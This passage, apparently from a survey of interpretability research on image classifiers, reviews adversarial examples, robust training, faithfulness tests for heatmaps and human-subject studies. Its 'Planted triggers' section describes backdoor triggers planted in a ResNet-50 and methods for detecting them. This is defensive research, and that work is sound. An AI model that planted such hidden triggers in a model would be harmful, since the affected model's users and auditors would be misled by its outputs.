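These explanations all treat the network's response as a mistake. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that adversarial changes often exploit patterns that predict the label, although people can't see them.

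They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose y f(x) has an average of 0.8 for each of two features. If an adversary can lower it by at most 0.3 for the first feature, 0.5 remains and the feature is robust. If the adversary can lower it by 2 for the second, the average falls to −1.2 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it never tests them against an adversary.

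Their main experiment trains a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Store it with the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

The new class was chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad classes.

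| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule results are more surprising, because a network that had learned from the visible content of the images would call every real dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network must have learned patterns from the invisible changes that also occur in real photographs of cats. This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool others. Network designs that learned more from the altered images were easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

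Several researchers replied in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the altered images with random labels also contain faint robust clues to the new label, which account for at least 23.5 of about 88 percentage points of accuracy. Such clues are a less likely explanation for the result when the labels follow the fixed rule, because the much stronger visible features then point to the wrong answer.

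Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) examines the definition of such features. If we take a robust feature and add a useless number that an adversary can easily change, the sum counts as useful and non-robust but contains no new information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on normal images, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition does.

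In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks. Training on them did not produce a good classifier, so they seem to exploit faults in one network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result; they had never claimed to explain every adversarial example.

The evidence therefore supports both kinds, but it is still unclear how common each one is. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposed separating "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of weights, from examples that use non-robust features.

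If some of the noise in the saliency maps and class visualisations in earlier sections consists of features that the network uses, blurring it away makes the pictures clearer but less faithful. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the network is trained differently. This is too strong, since an occlusion map can correctly show that a region matters without showing which pattern in it is responsible. The problem is more serious for methods that try to draw the feature.

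### Networks trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training, also called robust training, discourages non-robust features. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Robust training minimises the average of

max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y),

so before each update, a program looks for the small change δ that does the most damage to each image.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) compares ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 using feature inversion. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues altered one photograph to match a second photograph's feature vector in the last hidden layer. With the ordinary network, the result usually still looked like the first photograph. So two images can be nearest neighbours in this layer and have nothing visible in common, although such pairs need not occur in a normal collection. With the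 robust network, the result resembled the second photograph. When they allowed only small changes, they could still match the features in the ordinary network but not in the robust one.

Gradient ascent on single neurons, without any regulariser, also produced meaningless patterns in the ordinary network and recognisable ones in the robust network. The recognisable patterns also appeared in the test photographs that activated the same neurons most. Engstrom and colleagues argue that these pictures come from the network alone. The search itself adds no prior, but they also describe robust training as a way of imposing a human prior, so the prior is now in the weights instead of the visualisation method.

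Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same approach to generate whole pictures. They drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of a class, so it already had some of the class's typical colours and layout, and then raised the class score. On ImageNet, the results had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. This score is high when another classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes. The pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can raise the confidence of other networks too. The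 high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures are realistic.

The robust ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, compared with 57.4% for the AlexNet copy that Nguyen and colleagues fooled, so recognisable pictures do not show that a classifier is accurate. Robust training also does not remove every misleading feature. Santurkar and colleagues found that one robust network trained to tell horses from zebras had learned little about the animals, apparently because it could rely on the backgrounds. Changing a picture of a horse to raise the network's "zebra" score therefore did not produce a convincing zebra.

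## Tests with a known answer

How convincing a heatmap looks is not evidence about the network. A map that highlights a dog's face convinces people because they would look at the face too. As earlier sections showed, an edge detector can produce a similar picture, and an accurate map of a network that relies on the grass would look wrong. Many comparisons of methods, such as those for SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, still depended on how the pictures looked.

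Randomising a network's weights can reveal that a map doesn't depend on what the network learned, but it can't show that the map is right. To go further, researchers can remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure the effect on the network. They can also build the network or its training data so that they know in advance what a correct explanation would show.

### Deletion and insertion

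A deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A lower area is better, because a good map should rank the pixels the network depends on most first. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced RISE, popularised both tests.

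The program still has to replace deleted pixels with something, so these tests have the same fill problem as occlusion. Image B = (0.6, 0.9) in the two-pixel network has only two possible rankings. The table shows the class score before deletion, after one pixel and after both, followed by the area:

| Fill | Left pixel deleted first | Right pixel deleted first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.5, 0, 0 (area 0.375) | 1.5, 0.6, 0 (area 0.675) |
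| Mid-grey | 1.5, 1.2, 0 (area 0.975) | 1.5, 0.4, 0 (area 0.575) |

A map that ranks the left pixel first wins the deletion test with black fill and loses it with grey. The earlier occlusion maps of image B ranked the left pixel first with black fill and the right pixel first with grey, so each map wins the test that uses its own fill. This is circular, because a test that deletes pixels favours methods that delete pixels, including the greedy searches described earlier.

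### Retraining after removal

Deletion also produces images unlike any the network saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the input values in each ImageNet picture with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures damaged this way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and most of the original drop came from the images being unlike the training data.

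They therefore proposed ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative, using the worst possible ranking, which removed the informative inputs last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to be removed too.

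On photographs, they compared each method with a random ranking and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. These are the accuracies after removing the top 90%:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% |
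| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

Three standard gradient methods did worse than both controls. SmoothGrad did no better, leaving an accuracy of 83.14% on Food 101, almost the same as with nothing removed. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than chance. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy gradients. (The table gives the versions based on plain gradients.)

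The results were poor partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed values, which put those with large negative gradients last. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues uses absolute values instead. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the three standard methods did slightly better than random, so it is fair to describe these maps as about as good as chance rather than worse.

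Squaring alone doesn't explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, which a new network can often work out from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this explanation. In its ROAR test on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did much better than those two methods and slightly better than the paper's own. Smoothing the maps from the paper's method closed that gap, although smoothing adds no information about the network, so ROAR partly measures how smooth a map is.

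ROAR, like its later variant DiffROAR (described with the saliency maps), tests new networks that may not use the same features as the original. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that when several parts of an image carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy rather than to a particular prediction.

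### When the hole gives away the answer

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem, which is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. Their analysis uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. For class C, mask M and filled image x′,

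I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape, and the third is the part of that shape information that the filled image hides.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and both are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information. A perfect map always marks the object. Once the program removes the object, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, but the position of the hole reveals it. With a flat fill, the new network can detect the hole, and the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The network is fully accurate, so the perfect map gets the worst possible result. If the fill hid the hole completely, the sum would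 be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct.

Rong and colleagues' test, ROAD (remove and debias), fills in the removed pixels with a weighted average of their neighbours plus a little noise. In a row of pixels with values 0.2, missing, missing and 0.8, it solves for missing values that each equal the average of their neighbours, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. This fill is much harder to detect than a grey patch, though it can't always hide the mask entirely. They also found that with this fill they could skip the retraining without much change in the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. Earlier tests had ranked three versions of integrated gradients differently depending on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first, but with ROAD both orders gave the same ranking.

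### Four fills for one breast-scan classifier

A study from September 2026 shows how far the choice of fill can still change the verdict. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested heatmaps for a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The network is a vision transformer with an accuracy of only 57%, so the results say more about the tests than about convolutional networks. The table gives the deletion area for some of the methods, and lower is better:

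| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Attention masking makes the transformer ignore a patch, so the patch needs no replacement value. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. With black fill, all the methods look about as good as random, with HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area is a third smaller than random's. The black and white values lay outside the range of intensities in the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the resulting unnatural images hid the differences between methods.

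Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole deletion curve, but Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% (0.110 against 0.117). When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, the area under its deletion curve rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, so part of its advantage over methods that ignore the class comes from targeting a specific class. In the malignant scan the researchers display, every class-specific map highlighted the lesion, so a doctor could not have predicted from that example which methods would do well.

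### A network with weights set by hand

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. To find out which evaluations to trust, one needs a network whose workings are already known. Training a network on simple artificial images isn't enough, because it may ignore some of the informative objects in them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge.

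They therefore set all the weights of a 17-layer convolutional network by hand. It counts the pixels of certain colours and names the commonest. ReLUs are enough to recognise an exact colour value N:

I_{>i}(v) = ReLU(ReLU(v − i) − ReLU(v − i − 1))

I_N(v) = ReLU(I_{>N−1}(v) − I_{>N}(v)).

For whole numbers v, the first function is 1 if v is greater than i and 0 otherwise, so the second is 1 only when v equals N. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, identify a colour. Every pixel of a target colour adds the same amount to its class score, so the correct map is known. Pixels of the class's own colour count towards the class, pixels of rival colours count against it after softmax, and background pixels have no effect.

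Zhang and colleagues graded each map by precision (the share of its total attribution that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (the share of the correct map that it recovers). A method passed if the harmonic mean of the two was at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | Pass with the true background colour as the baseline, fail with black |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on the program that divides the image into pieces |
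| DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP | Passes if signs are ignored, fails if they count |
| Grad-CAM | Passes for evidence in favour of the class, compared with a blurred version of the correct map |

The background was nearly black, at (20, 20, 20) on a scale from 0 to 255. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed even with this small error in the baseline, presumably because the background then differs from the baseline and receives attribution too. The true baseline is unknown for photographs.

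Zhang and colleagues also used the known answer to evaluate the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the methods by their scores on each test and by how closely they matched the correct maps. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.61 for deletion and 0.42 for insertion. When they altered the network to respond erratically to colours outside its design, imitating a trained network's response to unfamiliar images, the correlations fell to 0.47 and 0.02. The insertion test was therefore useless for choosing a method in that setting.

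This network is much simpler than a trained one. It adds up separate pixels, so it doesn't test whether a method can handle parts that matter only in combination, as in the neuron h1. A method that passes may still fail on a real network, but the network's complexity can't explain a failure here.

### Captions of known reliability

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collected pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each one. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object. In the others, a random word replaced the name with a set probability, up to 100%. They trained four networks, each on captions of different reliability, then tested them on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the picture. Every network relied more on the picture than on the caption for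 cabs, but for cucumbers the network's reliance depended on how reliable the captions had been.

Fifty people recruited online then looked at integrated gradients and SmoothGrad saliency maps for two of the networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four pictures with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map conveyed the correct answer, the other type didn't.

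Kim and colleagues did better with their own method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The researcher supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer from those of random images. The direction v, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, represents the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the derivative of the class score along v is positive. In the two-pixel network, the derivative of the class score with respect to (h1, h2) is always (3, 1). For a concept with direction (0.6, −0.8), the derivative along v is therefore 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1.0 for every image. Since this is always positive, the TCAV score is 1. Because random images also produce a direction, researchers typically repeat the training 500 times and reject concepts whose scores are not consistently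 different from 0.5.

The TCAV scores for pictures and captions closely followed the networks' accuracy without captions. But TCAV started with the two concepts already defined, while the participants had to infer each concept's importance from heatmaps. The experiment also didn't test occlusion, and including it would have been circular, since removing a caption to see whether accuracy falls is itself a kind of occlusion.

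### Cues nobody has told the user about

An engineer checking a network for faults usually has no list of concepts to compare. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue in the training images of one class, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images the network had put in other classes. They treated the network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class. For a normal network, fewer than 10% could switch for any cue and class.

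They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation by comparing maps in three ways:

- **Known cue.** Does the reliant network's map mark the cue when the image contains it? The maps could reveal tags and stripes, but were less effective for blur.
- **Unknown cue.** On images without the cue, do maps from the reliant and normal networks differ? The differences were not clear enough to reveal the fault.
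- **False alarm.** Do the maps also mark the cue when the network ignores it? They were prone to doing so.

The result for unknown cues is partly due to the fact that a heatmap can mark only what is in the image, so a map of an X-ray without a tag can't mark the tag. False alarms are a more serious fault because they undermine the method even when the engineer has guessed the right cue.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants heard in advance about possible misleading cues. Each saw either the predictions alone or explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or a ranking of influential training images. None of the explanations helped people who had not heard about the cues. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

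*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It proposes a score that researchers can compute for any type of explanation. This disagreement leaves that question open for activation methods, because all the heatmaps Adebayo and colleagues tested came from gradients.

### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared both groups of methods on the same kind of fault. They retrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a few altered examples, so that each of 12 triggers, or "trojans", produced a particular wrong label. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

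| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | A piggy bank in the style of jellybeans becomes a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 31–43% |

For the patch triggers, Casper and colleagues computed heatmaps with 16 methods on 100 images that contained a trigger, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's location. They then repeated the test with VGG-19. Most methods did not clearly beat a simple edge detector. Plain saliency, LIME and three other methods did modestly better than it on average, but only occlusion beat it consistently. This is the clearest evidence here in favour of an activation method. However, the test suited occlusion, which works by covering solid blocks,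 because the triggers were solid 64-pixel squares. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion can miss very small features, very large ones and features that act in combination.

Heatmaps help only if someone already has a picture with the trigger in it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble images. For each method, 100 people saw the ten best results for each trigger and had to pick the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the results of all nine methods together. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

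Class visualisation with Olah's Fourier method showed no convincing success. Visualising the same output neuron with a CPPN, the pattern-generating program from the fooling-image experiments, was among the best methods on average. Both methods visualised the same neuron in the same network, so the difference came from the prior. Visualising ten inner neurons that strongly affected the target class worked less well than visualising the class itself, perhaps because the network used many neurons together to recognise a trigger.

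The other leading methods search for a patch that changes the label when pasted into many pictures. One of them adjusts the activations inside an image generator until its output has this effect. Another, called SNAFUE, combines this gradient search with nearest-neighbour retrieval:

1. Synthesise patches that push pictures towards the target class.
2. Compute their feature vectors in the last hidden layer.
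3. Find the 300 most similar patches in a collection of 265,457 real ones, leaving out any that the network already associates with the target class.
4. Paste each one into test pictures and keep the ten that work best.

The result is a set of real images, which are easier to describe than synthetic patterns, and their effect has already been checked. In a separate experiment on a ResNet-18 with no planted triggers, a SNAFUE search showed that pasting a picture of a cat onto one of an envelope could change the network's label to "carton".

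No single method helped people find the triggers more than half the time on average, and none worked for style triggers. People who saw the results of all nine methods did best, though the advantage over the best single method was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues caution that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

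## Tests with people

An explanation can be correct and still mislead the person reading it. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who studied saliency maps did little better than chance at telling whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Researchers therefore also test explanations by giving people tasks that have a right answer. In a prediction task, participants see an explanation and predict how a unit or network will respond to another image. In an error-detection task, they decide whether the network's label is correct. People can do well at error detection without understanding the network, since someone who knows birds can recognise a wrong bird label without the explanation.

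### Photographs and synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared top-activating photographs with feature visualisations on InceptionV1. Each unit tested was a channel, with its activation averaged over positions. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. These reference images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with Olah's method. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time.

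In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images (ranges are two standard errors). Without any reference images, they were close to chance. With photographs they were also more confident and, on correct trials, about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who scored 91 ± 3% with photographs and 72 ± 4% with synthetic images. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than the others. Using channels picked for their clear visualisations made no significant difference either.

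Synthetic images help people predict what a channel responds to, but photographs, which Borowski and colleagues included only as a baseline, help more. Papers often show just one synthetic image per unit, which is much less informative. When participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, their accuracy was 73 ± 4% with photographs and 64 ± 5% with synthetic images.

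### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Supporters of feature visualisation expect it to isolate the cause of an activation better than top photographs do. Top photographs can't separate features that usually occur together, but a synthetic image might show a dog's eye without the rest of the face. If it does, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what happens to the activation when part of a photograph is missing.

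Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this prediction on InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). For each channel, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covered. They placed the square to reduce the activation as much as possible in one copy and as little as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

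The study involved 323 crowdworkers. The main comparison used five groups of 50 people. Four groups each saw a different kind of reference image, and the fifth saw none. Accuracy was 67 ± 4% with synthetic images (the abstract gives 68%) and 60 ± 3% with no references. It was 66% to 67% for the groups that saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

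Even the small benefit over having no references may overstate what people learned about the channels. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, without using any information about the channel.

Synthetic images did as well as photographs in this test, but they did not show the special advantage that supporters had claimed for them. The test may have been too coarse to detect one. A 90-pixel square covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel photograph, so it would often hide both a dog's eye and much of its face. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the activations of the two copies differed more, which suggests that in some trials there was little difference to detect.

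### Larger networks and less extreme images

Larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret, because with more units, each feature is more likely to have its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on nine networks, using the same task as Borowski and colleagues. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses for 767 units, of which about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

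The study found no benefit from larger networks or larger training sets. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer did slightly worse than the much older InceptionV1, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network where the study compared the two. Adversarial training made the synthetic images for a ResNet-50 significantly more helpful, which fits the clearer pictures such networks produce. Photographs were still far better.

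The 80% accuracy was measured with the photographs that had the highest and lowest activations in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

The two-pixel network shows how someone can pass an easy test with a wrong explanation. A person who wrongly thinks that h2 detects a bright left pixel will still correctly pick (0.85, 0.05) over (0.1, 0.9) as the image that activates h2 more, because the activations are 0.8 and 0. But the same person will wrongly pick (0.9, 0.8) over (0.5, 0.1), where the activations are 0.1 and 0.4.

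Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the task. They replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored at chance, but they got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could apparently eliminate the wrong answer because it resembled the weakly activating photographs. If those all show corn, for example, the right answer is probably the picture without corn.

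This shortcut makes it harder to compare networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26, so their order reverses. The shortcut doesn't explain why photographs beat synthetic images, because Borowski and colleagues found the same result when they showed no weakly activating images.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

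To remove the shortcut, Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without multiple-choice answers. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

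Clicks were scored against a RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels at or below the value at the click, and p_μ the share at or below the heatmap's average value. For clicks above the average, the score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ).

If p = 0.9 and p_μ = 0.6, the score is 0.875. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5 whether the feature is active in one small spot or across the whole image.

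The median score was 86% for a transformer trained on labelled images and ranged from 71% to 80% across four general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP and DINOv3. Participants were most confident when describing features from DINOv2, but their clicks were least accurate for that model, so people's confidence is weak evidence that they understand a feature.

Models whose features were active in smaller regions tended to have higher click scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The comparison covered only six models, and both measurements depend on RISE heatmaps. The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood the unit.

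Colin and colleagues also rescored the clicks with another heatmap method. The models stayed in broadly the same order, but all the scores fell, so the exact percentages depend on which heatmap method is used to define a correct answer. The experiment can't show whether photographs or synthetic images are better, because every participant saw a MACO visualisation, nine top photographs and their heatmaps together.

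### The case for synthetic images

Supporters of synthetic images can object that Borowski and colleagues favoured photographs as references by also using photographs as the test images. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. This is a good answer for someone predicting a network's ordinary behaviour, but it is less convincing for someone looking for rare or hidden features, which may not appear in a collection of photographs. Photographs can also be less trustworthy than synthetic images. Nanfack and colleagues, for example, changed a channel's top photographs while barely affecting its synthetic images.

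The main comparisons also tested only one method, published in 2017. Görgün and colleagues compared their newer method, VITAL, with other visualisation methods in a study with 58 participants. Participants rated how well each image matched a word or a set of strongly activating photographs, and described some of the images. VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods, and the descriptions of its images were closer to the correct class.

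These results show that people can recognise what VITAL's images depict, which was often difficult with earlier methods. The results are weaker evidence that the images help people predict what a network will do. VITAL borrows so much from real photographs that we would expect its images to resemble them. Görgün and colleagues also report that VITAL did best in a simpler multiple-choice test.

How easily people can interpret a visualization depends on the network as well as the method. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covered-patch test that used MACO and Olah's method on three networks. Participants found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet50 or VGG16, two convolutional networks. Results for InceptionV1 may therefore not apply to other designs.

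### Judging whether a label is right

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested several heatmap methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. How much each method helped people understand the network varied widely between scenarios.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared heatmaps with nearest neighbours in an error-detection task. Participants saw a photograph, the label that a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some received no further help. Others also saw either one type of heatmap or the three training images of the predicted class whose features in the last convolutional layer were closest to the photograph's. The main study had 320 participants, about half for ImageNet and half for a collection of 120 dog breeds.

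| Help given in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Heatmap of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, people who saw nearest neighbours did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the heatmap that did not depend on the classifier. No heatmap method was significantly better than another. With dog breeds, people who saw nearest neighbours or extremal perturbations did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score.

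Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful. The main study therefore didn't test the plain saliency map.

The test images included far more errors than usual. A third were photographs the network had labelled correctly, a third were ordinary mistakes and a third were adversarial examples. A participant who rejected every label would therefore score about 67%, better than any group managed on dogs, although participants did not know the proportions.

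The results look different for ordinary photographs alone, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the original collections. Nguyen and colleagues compared people with a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.79% of the time, and people who saw only the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time. The best group with heatmaps reached 88.77%. All the heatmap groups did better than the rule, including the one whose maps did not depend on the classifier. Some of the benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object rather than from showing how the network made its decision.

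On ordinary dog photographs, people shown nearest neighbours did best, at 82.88%, compared with 81.14% for the rule. Everyone else did worse than the rule. The low overall score for nearest neighbours on dogs therefore came from the adversarial examples, where the neighbours were often of a breed very similar to the real one, so the wrong label looked plausible to people who weren't dog experts.

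All participants, including those with no extra help, saw a definition and three random examples of the predicted class, so the advantage of nearest neighbours on ImageNet must come from more than having examples. A close match probably makes it easier to notice a difference that matters, such as the wrong pattern on a bird.

Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same test on ImageNet. The six who used nearest neighbours scored 76.67% on average, and the five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.00%. These groups are very small, but the difference is in the same direction as in the main study.

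Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether common automatic scores could replace such tests. One score measures whether the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object, and two others measure how well the heatmap overlaps the box. None had a correlation above 0.22 with how well people judged the labels. A heatmap can show where a dog is without helping people identify its breed.

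### Anticipating a network's mistakes

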